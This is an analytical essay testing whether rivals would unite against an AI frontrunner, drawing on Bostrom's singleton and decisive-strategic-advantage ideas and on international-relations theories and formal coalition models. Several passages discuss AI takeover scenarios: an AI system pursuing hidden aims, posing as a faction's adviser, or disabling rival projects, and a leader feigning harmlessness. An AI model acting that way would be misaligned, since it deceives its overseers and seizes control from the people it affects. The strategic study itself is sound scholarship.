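# Would rivals unite against an AI leader? Balance-of-power theory as an objection to the AI singleton

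## The singleton claim and the balancing objection

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to resist it. Some writers expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to establish one. Balance-of-power theory, a family of ideas from international relations, gives a reason to doubt this. States have often united against a state that threatened to dominate them all, and the rivals of an AI leader might do the same. Their success would depend on timing and relative strength as much as on motive.

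The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton two main powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom groups these together because each could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

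The balancing objection concerns a singleton that forms when one actor pulls ahead in technology and imposes itself on the rest. Nobody would have much reason to balance against a world republic that everybody had joined willingly. Bostrom's note also describes the imposed kind, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. For this idea he cites *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler.

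### From a technical lead to world dominance

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for the step between a lead and a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy, because the holder has to be safe from attack. A state that can ruin its rival but would not survive retaliation has only a deterrent.

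Bostrom's argument begins with the takeoff, his term for the move from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project to start will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects go through it together and none gains a decisive lead. A takeoff of moderate speed could have either outcome. To estimate the usual gap between competitors, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The nearest follower trailed the leader by one to sixty months. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

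The leader must then keep its lead while followers erode it by copying, spying and hiring away staff. Bostrom doubts that this effect keeps getting stronger as the gap widens. He compares a distant follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind for the riders in front to shelter him from the wind. A laggard may lack the equipment or understanding to use what it steals, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to sabotage its competitors or stop leaks.

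Even a lead shorter than the takeoff could be enough. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the "crossover", after which the system's contribution to its own improvement sets off a strong feedback loop and an intelligence explosion begins. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. A rival starts six months after the leader and moves at the same pace. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, while the rival reaches its crossover only in month fifteen. During those three months the rival is still improving slowly, and the leader can use the time to disable competing projects and make its position permanent.

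The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the rival only continues its own project. The example doesn't allow for a rival that anticipates the leader's advantage and pools its work with three other projects in month seven, or attacks the leader's data centres in month ten.

### Having the advantage and using it

An actor could hold a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the veto of the Security Council's permanent members in nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the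 plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, which tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

Bostrom lists several things that restrain human organisations in such a position. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding tenfold. Its leaders may accept moral limits, or be unsure what would happen if they tried to seize power. Conquest can cause appalling losses. Conspirators also have to fear each other: if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. An AI system that was a unified agent would not have this last problem, and it might lack the other inhibitions too. Greater superiority would also reduce the losses from conquest, whether the conqueror was an AI or a human organisation. A government able to disarm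 every other country at the press of a button, with no deaths and little damage, would face a temptation that Truman did not.

A leader's restraint gives rivals time to catch up, but they cannot know how much time they have. Their preparations to end the leader's advantage may also persuade the leader to use it.

### The objection and its five conditions

According to the balancing objection, an actor that pulls far ahead in AI alarms the others, so they unite against it. Their joint strength exceeds the leader's, so they stop it before it can dominate them, and no singleton forms. Bostrom allowed for something like this in 2005. He warned that creating a singleton by force would be costly and risky where opposing agencies have significant power. He also thought that if a singleton's disadvantages outweighed its advantages, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

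In international relations, balancing means acting to offset the power of a stronger or more threatening actor. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, as the Soviet Union did when it developed its atomic bomb. External balancing means finding allies, as France and Russia did against Germany in the 1890s. The opposite of balancing is bandwagoning, or siding with the stronger or threatening actor, as Italy did when it entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, with France already collapsing. A coalition member that bandwagons takes its strength out of the coalition and adds it to the leader's.

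For the objection to work, five things have to be true of the leader's rivals.

1. They see the lead: nobody organises against an advance they have not noticed.
2. They feel threatened by it: people who trust the leader, or expect a share of the winnings, have little reason to pay for stopping it.
3. They are strong enough together: ten rowing boats do not stop a warship.
4. They act in time: an alliance signed after the leader has won is worthless.
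5. They hold together: each member will be tempted to let the others carry the cost, or to make its own deal.

The objection needs all five steps to hold, so a leader escapes if any one of them fails. This makes the objection weaker than it sounds in conversation, where "everyone would gang up on them" seems like a single step. But Bostrom's route to a singleton is also a chain of steps, and a coalition needs only enough rivals to stop the leader.

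*Superintelligence* gives reasons to doubt several of the conditions. Bostrom does not rule out that intelligence agencies would completely fail to see the lead, because a secret project might pose as an ordinary software business and controversy might make the subject taboo for officials. He wrote in 2014, when few governments treated AI as a matter of national security, so his point about official inattention is more dated than his point about concealment. He also notes, on whether allies would hold together, that the United States hid its atomic bomb project from its Soviet ally during the war while working with Britain and Canada. Members of a joint AI project would have similar reasons for suspicion, because any of them might take the shared discoveries to a covert programme at home.

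Sharing also makes a coalition's discoveries harder to protect, because each additional person who knows them could leak or sell them to the leader, which would then have the coalition's research as well as its own. A single project can keep its secrets more easily than the rest of the world can. To match that secrecy, a coalition would need tight control over its members' laboratories and exports, which is much harder to arrange than a declaration of common purpose.

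### Who has argued for it and against it

Kokotajlo (2019) gives the clearest short statement of the objection, though he rejects it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he paraphrased a view he had heard several times, that technology rarely advances in jumps, that one project is unlikely to out-invent everyone else combined, and that "coalitions will act to counterbalance the technological advantage of the frontrunner". He added that people who hold this view often cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

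Christiano's own version appeared as a guest contribution to Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the edge outweighs its small size. War gives rivals a motive to hoard inventions, but even then he expected coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete everybody else. One member of the group replied that this overstated the requirement, because a project need not match the whole economy if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

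Christiano's claim differs from the one people cite him for. It relies more on trade and scale than on alarm at the leader, and the outcome he describes is a handful of factions, which is less reassuring than a general alliance against the leader. In the discussion below Grace's notes, he also conceded that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He disagreed with Bostrom about how likely such changes are.

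The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. In his long-running debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that one AI system could race ahead by improving itself, Hanson doubted that any single innovation would create such a large gap. Grace quotes him recalling that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. If he is right, no leader may get far enough ahead for rivals to need a coalition against it.

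Kokotajlo's reply also applies to a gradual, or "soft", takeoff. He argued that the technological gap between two rivals matters, not the number of years between them. A thirty-year lead in the industrial age would correspond to three years if progress ran ten times faster, and to less than four months if it ran a hundred times faster. The argument's weak point is its assumption that copying would not speed up equally. Bostrom accepts that the benefit of a short lead would disappear if espionage and other forms of diffusion accelerated as much as research did, though he is discussing a later breakthrough among machines that are already superintelligent.

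A more recent exchange concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, published a critical response, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's argument relies largely on defensive technology. In international relations terms, this is closer to internal balancing than to alliance, because the weaker parties make themselves harder to conquer and need less agreement with each other to do so.

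### A state, a company or an AI system

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different leaders. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the *Situational Awareness* essays, treats the leader as a state. It predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and presents the contest as one between the free world and China. Balance-of-power theory fits this case best because it was developed to explain how states behave. A state can also defend its laboratories. Bostrom expects that a powerful government unable to buy or steal a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. A nuclear-armed leader would therefore start with some protection against the most direct form of balancing.

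A company is subject to its government. *Superintelligence* lists expropriation, taxation and anti-monopoly law among the dangers to a frontrunner, and predicts that governments would nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff. Christiano likewise thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with seizing other people's. However, a government that seized the company would take over its lead, and other countries would then face the same technology in the hands of a state with an army. A company may also prefer to sell copies of its AI. Grace points out that an AI program could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because many different customers would control its copies.

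An AI system acting for itself would be the hardest leader to observe. Bostrom argues that its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, and it could pursue hidden aims for longer than a human organisation could. Its potential opponents include its makers, every government and other AI systems. Kokotajlo, in a comment on Grace's notes, gave a reason to doubt that a threat to all of humanity would unite people more readily than a threat from one country to another. His examples were Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and a great deal of local help. A takeover by an AI system might likewise look like a world war between human factions, one of which had the system as its strategic adviser. The members of that faction would be bandwagoning with the leader while believing they were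 balancing against their human enemies.

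## Theories of why weaker states combine, and why they often do not

Most scholars have expected states to balance against a rising power, but *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) notes that people who ran foreign policy have more often expected other states to join the winner. In 1947 the American official Dean Acheson warned that the loss of Greece to the Soviet Union would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of western Europe. Napoleon thought that his power would fail if he stopped winning victories. Each gain by an AI leader would make its next gain harder if the scholars are right, but easier if Acheson and Napoleon are.

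### Balancing against power

Kenneth Waltz gave modern balance-of-power theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The theory assumes that states are the main actors in a condition of anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, and that their primary aim is to survive. John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power rivalry, restates both assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*. With nobody to call for help, a state has to worry about any power strong enough to conquer it. Waltz concluded that states with a free choice will join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one endangers them.

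He contrasted this with a contest for the leadership of a political party. Candidates who drop out rush to support the front-runner, since they can still hope for a job and losing does not put them in danger. A state that helps a front-runner win may lose its independence. Disagreements about balancing in AI are often about which of these contests an AI race resembles. Waltz's logic gives strong reason to expect a coalition if second place means having no way to resist the winner, but little reason if it means a smaller share of a new industry.

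A balance of power can form even if no state wants one. On Waltz's account, as Christensen and Snyder (1990) summarise it in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, the international system rewards some kinds of behaviour and punishes others. States that ignore a dangerous neighbour suffer for it, and the survivors learn to be more careful. Such learning needs repeated rounds, and European states had centuries of them. A singleton would form only once, so the losers would have no later round in which to apply the lesson.

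Applied to AI, Waltz's theory predicts that the second-strongest state will build up its own AI and military strength, and that smaller states will lean towards it. How much these smaller states matter depends on the number of great powers. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, says that alliances mattered less to the Cold War superpowers than the strength each built for itself, because no other state was powerful enough to tip the balance. If two countries are far ahead of everyone else in AI, the main check on the leader will likewise be the other country's programme. The idea that many weak actors would pool their strength fits a world with several comparable AI powers better.

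Waltz expected states to join the weaker coalition only if it could deter an attack. Where it couldn't, he thought it unwise for weak states to confront strong ones. Writing about American dominance after the Cold War, he also accepted that his theory could predict a new balance but not when it would form. A balance that took thirty years to form would still count as a success for the theory, but it would come too late to help the rivals of an AI leader that needed only three years to become dominant.

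A deeper difficulty in using Waltz's theory against the singleton claim is that the theory assumes anarchy, which a singleton would end. Waltz held that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. His theory implies that states have reason to resist up to that point, but it cannot show that they will succeed. Mearsheimer goes further and argues that, because states often behave foolishly, Waltz's theory better explains how the world should work than how it has worked.

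### Balancing against threat

Power alone does not explain Cold War alliances well. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union and also attracted the stronger allies, the reverse of what Waltz's rule suggests. Stephen Walt proposed a correction in a 1985 article and then in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argues that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, its nearness, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. Western Europe feared the nearby Soviet army more than a stronger but distant United States that did not seem to want its territory.

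Walt found balancing far more common than bandwagoning, though he did not claim that it was universal. His evidence came from alliances in the Middle East and, in later work, Southwest Asia, and researchers have since run statistical tests on many more state systems. In Schweller's summary of the exceptions, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely when a state is weak, when it has no credible allies, or when one side has all but won a war. A large enough lead in AI would produce all three conditions at once. Researchers also use formal models to try to work out how large a gap in power has to be before weaker states stop opposing the leader.

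Applying Walt's four components to an AI leader gives a less uniform result than "rivals will feel threatened".

Total power is easiest to observe when it consists of people and heavy industry. A widely used index of national capability, which Defense Priorities mentions, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A country could train a far better AI model and change almost nothing on that list except its electricity use. If copies of the model then did the work of millions of engineers, rivals watching the usual indicators would notice late. They would learn more by watching chips and data centres, though they could not tell from these how well a laboratory was using them.

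A small country might also accept a leader's supremacy in exchange for access to its models, much as Cold War clients took weapons and loans. Walt, however, concludes that foreign aid is not by itself a powerful cause of alignment and rarely gives the donor much control. But the superpowers were competing suppliers, so Egypt could take Soviet weapons for years and then turn to Washington. A country that depended on the only provider of the best AI would have no such alternative, so the Cold War record probably understates how far the offer of access could lead countries to acquiesce. Walt's result should hold where a second supplier offers something nearly as good.

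Distance has traditionally limited how many states feel threatened by a powerful one, because armies and fleets lose strength as they travel. Even today, Defense Priorities notes, NATO's eastern members tend to fear Russia more than its western members do. Distance barely hinders software, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could reach New Zealand as easily as Poland. Distant states would therefore have reason for alarm, which should enlarge the potential coalition. But if distance no longer protects states from network attacks, there may be no safe position like the one from which Britain organised resistance to Napoleon and other continental powers. Behind the English Channel, Britain could wait, lend money to its allies and join the fighting when it chose. Occupying a country would still require moving soldiers or robots across the ground.

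Offensive capability frightens potential victims, but the ability to conquer very quickly can also persuade them that resistance is useless. AI's offensive capability would be hard to judge because the same system may be useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it. A rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons would become alarmed when an AI system could find its submarines or disable its command network, while a country without nuclear weapons would have reason to worry much earlier.

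Intent is harder to judge than any of these. Walt defends the democracies' slow response to Hitler because his intentions were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938. They reacted vigorously only after March 1939, when Germany occupied what remained of the Czech lands. Rivals of an AI leader could also wait for an unmistakable act, and in a fast race that act might come too late for them to respond. A government would buy many of the same chips whether it was building advanced AI for medicine or for conquest. The intent of an AI system with hidden aims would be even harder to judge.

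In Walt's theory, whether rivals unite against a leader therefore depends partly on how the leader behaves. A leader that shares benefits, accepts inspection and avoids threats may face little opposition even with a large lead. This is reassuring if the leader is sincere, but it also gives an insincere leader a reason to look harmless for as long as possible.

### Joining the stronger side for gain

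Schweller thought that Walt had made balancing look more common than it is. Walt counted a state as bandwagoning only if it aligned with the source of danger, and he studied states that already faced a serious external threat. In Schweller's view, the resulting theory covers only how states respond to threats and leaves out the many states that choose allies because they want something. He argues that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains, so a state can bandwagon without feeling threatened.

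His examples include Japan's decision to join the Axis in 1940 and Stalin's eagerness to fight Japan in 1945, when the war was nearly over and he could expect spoils for little effort. Napoleon's growing strength brought him alliances with Spain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, and Hitler's brought pacts with Poland, Romania, Hungary and the Soviet Union, among others. Some of these states sought safety as well as profit, so the examples don't cleanly separate the two motives, but they do show that states often ally with a rising power before they fight it.

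The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what states want. Waltz believed that their first concern is to keep their position in the system. Schweller replies that this is true only of satisfied states. A dissatisfied, or "revisionist", state may welcome a disturbance because it hopes to gain territory or influence. His theory explains alliances by the mixture of satisfied and dissatisfied states in the system, and he compares weaker, opportunistic states to jackals that follow a wolf to share its kill.

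On this view, whether an actor joins an AI leader depends less on how weak it is than on how unhappy it is with its present position. A country with a disputed border might side with an AI leader that promised it drones and intelligence to use against its neighbour. A laboratory in third place might do better by selling itself to the leader than by staying independent. An AI leader may also have more to offer than Napoleon did. Conquered land is limited, but new medicines and cheap automated labour could make every follower better off without taking anything from the others.

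Followers cannot enforce the offer once the leader has won. Austria and Prussia were allied with Napoleon in 1812 but were able to fight him in 1813 because they still had armies. A singleton's former helpers would have no such means, and would depend on its goodwill for whatever it had promised them. Actors who think this far ahead should want their rewards early, or should want to keep some strength of their own. Many will not think that far ahead, or will prefer a doubtful promise to none because they expect the leader to win with or without them.

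### Why coalitions fail when everyone would benefit

Rivals may fail to combine even if all of them feel threatened and none is tempted by spoils, because each can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. This is the common problem of free-riding. Suppose each of five rivals can spend 4 units of effort on restraining the leader, and each contribution spares every rival, including the contributor, 1 unit of harm. If all contribute, each spends 4 units and is spared 5, for a net gain of 1. A rival that stays out while the other four contribute spends nothing and is spared 4. Whatever the others do, a rival's contribution takes 4 units of effort and spares it only 1 more unit of harm, so each does better by staying out and nobody contributes.

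If resistance works only when all five take part, nobody can free-ride, because one absence ruins the effort. But each member still gains only 1 unit from the coalition, so the leader can break it by offering any one of them slightly more than that.

Buck-passing is free-riding in great-power politics. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would exhaust each other. Stalin declared in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire.

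In 1914 the powers had made the opposite mistake, which political scientists call chain-ganging. Each had tied itself so closely to its allies that a war involving one drew in the rest. France was so afraid of facing Germany alone that its leader, Raymond Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador in 1912 that if Russia went to war, France would too. Germany could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, because that would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

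Waltz's theory allows for both mistakes but doesn't predict which one states will make. Christensen and Snyder argue that it depends on whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage. In 1914 governments expected quick, decisive victories, so they thought an ally would be lost without immediate help. In the 1930s they remembered the trenches and expected any attacker to get stuck, so they thought they could safely let someone else fight first. Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong for their time. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders generalised from the last major war, and that the soldiers' preference for attack had more influence in 1914 than in the 1930s. Against the idea that ideology explains the weak response to Hitler, they point out that republican France had managed a tight alliance with autocratic Russia before 1914. The theory was built on these two wars,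 so fitting them is weak evidence for it, but it does explain the contrast with a single change in what governments believed.

For AI, the equivalent belief is about whether a lead can decide the contest quickly. Governments that have watched competitors copy software products may assume that any lead will shrink by itself. They would then pass the buck, leaving sanctions, espionage or a rival programme to whoever seems most worried. If progress then accelerated sharply, they would have repeated the error of the 1930s. Governments convinced that the first to build superintelligence wins everything would be more likely to form tight alliances early, but a reckless member might then drag the rest into a war by striking the leader's data centres. Christensen and Snyder add that where attack seems to have the advantage, a weak power may turn to surprise attack and a declining one to preventive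 war. A rival falling behind in AI could likewise decide to attack without waiting for a coalition.

The second-strongest country is less able to pass the buck than the others. Waltz argued that neither superpower could rely on smaller allies to oppose its rival, because those allies could not do it alone. If only one country could plausibly match an AI leader, it knows that no other country will. Weaker countries can rely on its effort, so the coalition may consist of one serious opponent and several countries that support it but contribute little.

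Governments can also fail to balance because of divisions at home. Schweller reviews several critics who made this argument against Walt. Robert Kaufman argued that democratic politics delays and dilutes balancing. Deborah Larson and Steven David observed that insecure rulers often care more about domestic enemies than foreign ones, and may accept a threatening power's help against their enemies at home. In 1994 Schweller thought Walt had answered these critics well, partly because such governments are weak and Walt's theory already predicts that weak states will bandwagon.

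Schweller later offered his own domestic explanation in *Unanswered Threats* (2006). A state underbalances, in his term, when it responds too weakly, or not at all, to a dangerous power that it cannot appease and that cannot be stopped without its help. He traces this to elites who disagree about the threat, rivalry among those elites, a divided society, and a government afraid of losing office if it demands sacrifices. France in the 1930s had all four problems, and parts of the French right feared the left at home more than they feared Germany.

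Balancing against an AI leader could divide a country in similar ways. Its defence ministry might want to restrict the leader's products while its hospitals and software firms depended on them. Its experts might disagree about whether the lead was dangerous or real. Acting would bring immediate, visible losses, while the benefit would be preventing a harm that people would then never see. Underbalancing is particularly damaging in the second-strongest state, because the other rivals may be counting on that state to act.

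### When followers accept a leader

Hegemonic stability theory gives a different reason why weaker states may not combine. A dominant power can keep order by supplying goods that others value, and the others accept its lead because they are better off with it. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and severe because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. In his account, the stabilising country had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, continue lending abroad during a downturn and provide emergency credit in a financial panic.

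The free-riding problem helps to explain why a dominant power might do this. When many similar countries share the benefits of order, each prefers to let the others provide it. A country large enough to receive a big share of the benefits may find it worthwhile to provide order alone, so the same incentives that break up a coalition of equals can sustain a single leader.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that a dominant power makes rules that suit itself and backs them with force and prestige, although other states may benefit from them too. A state will try to overturn this arrangement when it expects to gain more than it would lose. Because countries grow at different rates, a challenger eventually reaches that point, and the result has often been a major war.

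American dominance after the Cold War is the obvious evidence for hegemonic stability theory. In 2004, Walt found that power was about as unequal as it had ever been, but he saw little sign of a serious anti-American alliance. He argued that this was because most major powers saw little threat from the United States. A hegemonic stability theorist would point to the open markets and military protection that the United States provided. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a country that protects others also seems less threatening to them. Duncan Snidal, a critic of the theory, pointed out in 1985 that a dominant power may force others to pay for the order it provides, and that a small group of states could supply the same goods together.

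An AI leader might win acceptance by curing diseases or defending other countries' computer systems. Sharing access to its models would fit Kindleberger's argument poorly, because the leader could cut off any country that misbehaved, making access closer to a reward for obedience. Preventing the release of dangerous AI systems would fit better, since every country would benefit whether or not it cooperated. Followers persuaded by such benefits would not feel threatened, so the balancing objection would fail at its second condition.

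Past followers, however, accepted a leader that they might one day overtake. Gilpin's cycle depends on other countries growing faster than the dominant one. If AI let the leader grow faster than everyone else permanently, other countries could not overtake it this way. Countries that understood this might refuse to accept its leadership, even if they would have accepted an ordinary great power's. But they would have to refuse while they were receiving benefits from the leader and its dominance was still only a forecast.

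The table shows what each theory implies if one actor takes a clear lead in AI. The theories differ most on what the second-strongest actor would do. Most imply that a very weak actor has little reason to resist on its own, so the balancing objection depends largely on what a few strong rivals do.

| Theory | Second-strongest actor | Very weak actor |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz's balance of power | Builds up its own AI and military strength, and takes allies where they help | Joins the weaker side if that side can protect it; otherwise avoids provoking the leader |
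| Walt's balance of threat | Resists if the leader looks aggressive and able to attack; may tolerate a leader that seems benign | Seeks protection from others; sides with the leader if it has no credible allies |
| Schweller's bandwagoning for profit | Resists if satisfied with its position; if dissatisfied, bargains for a share of the gains | Joins the leader if it is dissatisfied and the reward is attractive |
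| Christensen and Snyder's buck-passing and chain-ganging | Waits for others if it thinks the leader cannot win quickly, unless no one else could oppose the leader; commits early if it fears a quick defeat | Leaves the cost to stronger rivals |
| Schweller's underbalancing | Responds late or half-heartedly if its elites or society are divided | Its effort is too small to affect the result, so the theory has little to add |
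| Hegemonic stability theory | Accepts the leader while the benefits exceed the gains from a challenge; challenges if it grows strong enough | Accepts the leader and enjoys the goods it supplies |

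## Models of how large and how fast a gap defeats a coalition

A coalition can beat a leader that is slightly stronger than any one of its members, but not a leader a thousand times stronger than all of them together. Political scientists have built models to find the point at which resistance stops working. Some models examine the leader's share of power, and others examine how fast that share grows.

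### The security curve

Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, draws a curve in which a state's security rises, falls and then rises again as its power grows. He defines power as the state's capabilities relative to everyone else's, and security as its probability of survival.

Extra power makes a state safer until the state holds about one-third of the military capabilities in the system. Up to that point, the added power attracts allies and deters enemies, and opponents have little reason to combine because organising an alliance would be more trouble than the danger justifies. Fiammenghi calls this point the security threshold. He took the one-third figure from a study of European balancing by Jack Levy and William Thompson, and he offers it only as a first approximation for Europe's continental powers.

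Between one-third and about 45%, extra power makes the state less safe. Its allies start to worry more about its control over them than about their common enemies, and some leave. Neutral states realise that they will have to submit if one side wins outright, so they join the opposition while it still has a chance. In 1887 Germany was at the centre of a network of agreements that protected it, but by 1908 it was less secure despite being much stronger.

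At about 45%, the state reaches what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold. No coalition can then defeat it, so weaker states bandwagon with it, and its security again increases as its power grows.

Fiammenghi judges balancing by its effect on the strong state's security, not by how many states take each side. Many small states and some great powers sided with Napoleon, but Austria, Britain and Russia were strong enough to put France's survival at risk repeatedly. An AI leader could likewise sign up forty governments and still be in danger from two powerful ones that refused.

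If the curve is right, an AI leader would be in most danger in the middle range. It could stop before reaching that range, as Fiammenghi thinks Britain did after the Napoleonic Wars, when it strengthened its position at sea and sought no territory in Europe. Or it could try to get through the middle range before a coalition formed. The curve does not include time, so it cannot show whether this would work, but Fiammenghi accepts that balancing fails when a state rises too quickly for others to oppose it effectively.

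The curve fits a contest between two AI powers less well. Fiammenghi designed it for systems with several great powers and expects the lower threshold to be higher when there are only two, since each starts with a larger share. He also treats internal balancing as relatively ineffective, although a two-country race would depend mainly on it.

### Why the limit lies below one half

If allies could combine their strength without loss, a leader would need more than half of all capabilities to be safe from them. William Wohlforth rejected this arithmetic in a 1999 article on unipolarity, a system in which one power is far stronger than any other but does not control them all. Fiammenghi quotes his objection that "alliance politics always impose costs". Allies have to agree on their aims, divide the burden and coordinate forces that each government built for its own purposes. Stephen Brooks and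 Wohlforth developed the argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008), holding that the usual pressure to balance stops working once power is concentrated enough. Fiammenghi uses the argument to explain why no coalition formed against American primacy.

Fiammenghi's 45% limit amounts to assuming that allies lose about 18% of their combined strength by having to work together. Let c, the cooperation efficiency, be the fraction of that strength a coalition can use. A leader with a share s of all capabilities faces rivals who hold 1 − s, so the two sides are equal when s = c(1 − s), which gives s = c/(1 + c). With perfect cooperation, c is 1 and the limit is 50%. A limit of 45% corresponds to a c of about 0.82. If allies lost half their strength, the limit would fall to one-third, which is where Fiammenghi expects balancing to begin, so they would already be too weak when they became alarmed.

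In AI, c would depend heavily on how the allies organised their work. Three equal allies who trained one model on their pooled chips might lose very little. If each ran a secret programme that repeated the others' experiments, the three would have the research output of one, and c would be about 0.33. A leader with a quarter of the world's capabilities would then be safe from the coalition.

The threshold argument is hard to test because when no one balances against a very strong state, resistance may be hopeless or the other states may not feel threatened. Fixing the threshold in advance would help separate these explanations. But Fiammenghi suspects that researchers may have to work out the threshold separately for each state system, which would make it easier to choose one that fits what happened.

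### Why a leader with exactly half may be safe to live with

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) worked out mathematically which states would survive in a simplified world. Each state has some amount of a resource that it can divide and transfer, and the side with more of it wins any war. Leaders want as much of the resource as they can get, but put their country's survival first. Before joining an alliance or an attack, they consider the situation it would create and what the other states would do next.

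In this model, a state with more than half of the resource can conquer everyone else. If no state has that much, a state survives only if it is "essential", meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Suppose four states have 45, 25, 20 and 10 units. The smallest is essential because its 10 units would give a majority to either the leader or the other two states combined, each of which has 45. If the four instead have 30, 30, 30 and 10, the smallest is not essential. Any two of the larger states can win without it, and one larger state cannot win with only its help, so the others can divide its resources among themselves. A small state can therefore be safer beside a near-dominant leader than beside three larger states of equal size.

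Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define the theory's two kinds of stability in a later book. A system is stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty, which requires every state to be essential. Resources are stable when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others, which requires one state to have exactly half of all resources.

This is surprising, because a state with half of all resources looks like the most dangerous one possible. Suppose A has 50 units, B has 30 and C has 20. A coalition needs more than 50 units to win, so B and C cannot win without A, even together. Neither will help A gain anything, because with 51 units A could then conquer its helper. A has no reason to join an attack that brings it nothing. No winning coalition forms, so each state keeps what it has.

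A threatened state can use this logic to save itself. If A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25, then A and B could attack C and split what it has. C can prevent this by giving A 10 units, which leaves the three with 50, 35 and 15. A then has exactly half of the total, the most B would have allowed it to take, so it has no reason to fight. In this model, appeasing the leader preserves the balance, provided that the gift brings the leader to exactly half.

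Later, in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) assumed that states had no outside means of enforcing agreements. They found that a balance of power could still protect every state, but claimed to have shown this only for "at least one world", which they compared to the frictionless planes of physics.

Friction would change the result a great deal. If the coalition's efficiency were 0.9, a leader would need only about 47% of the resource to overpower everyone else, and C's gift of 10 units would let A win. Unequal growth would have the same effect, because a leader with exactly half the resource, whose AI improved slightly faster than its rivals', would pass the halfway mark almost at once without attacking anybody. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose added growth, war costs, geography and preventive war to the simple version of the theory.

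### Why rivals must act early or not at all

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War is costly and risky, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. The two could split whatever they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the losses of war. Fearon concluded that essentially two things could prevent such a deal. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

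Commitments are difficult to make when the balance of power is changing. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Even a sincere rising state could not prove that its next government, or the same government with more power, would keep its word. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war to stop its opponent from becoming too strong to resist.

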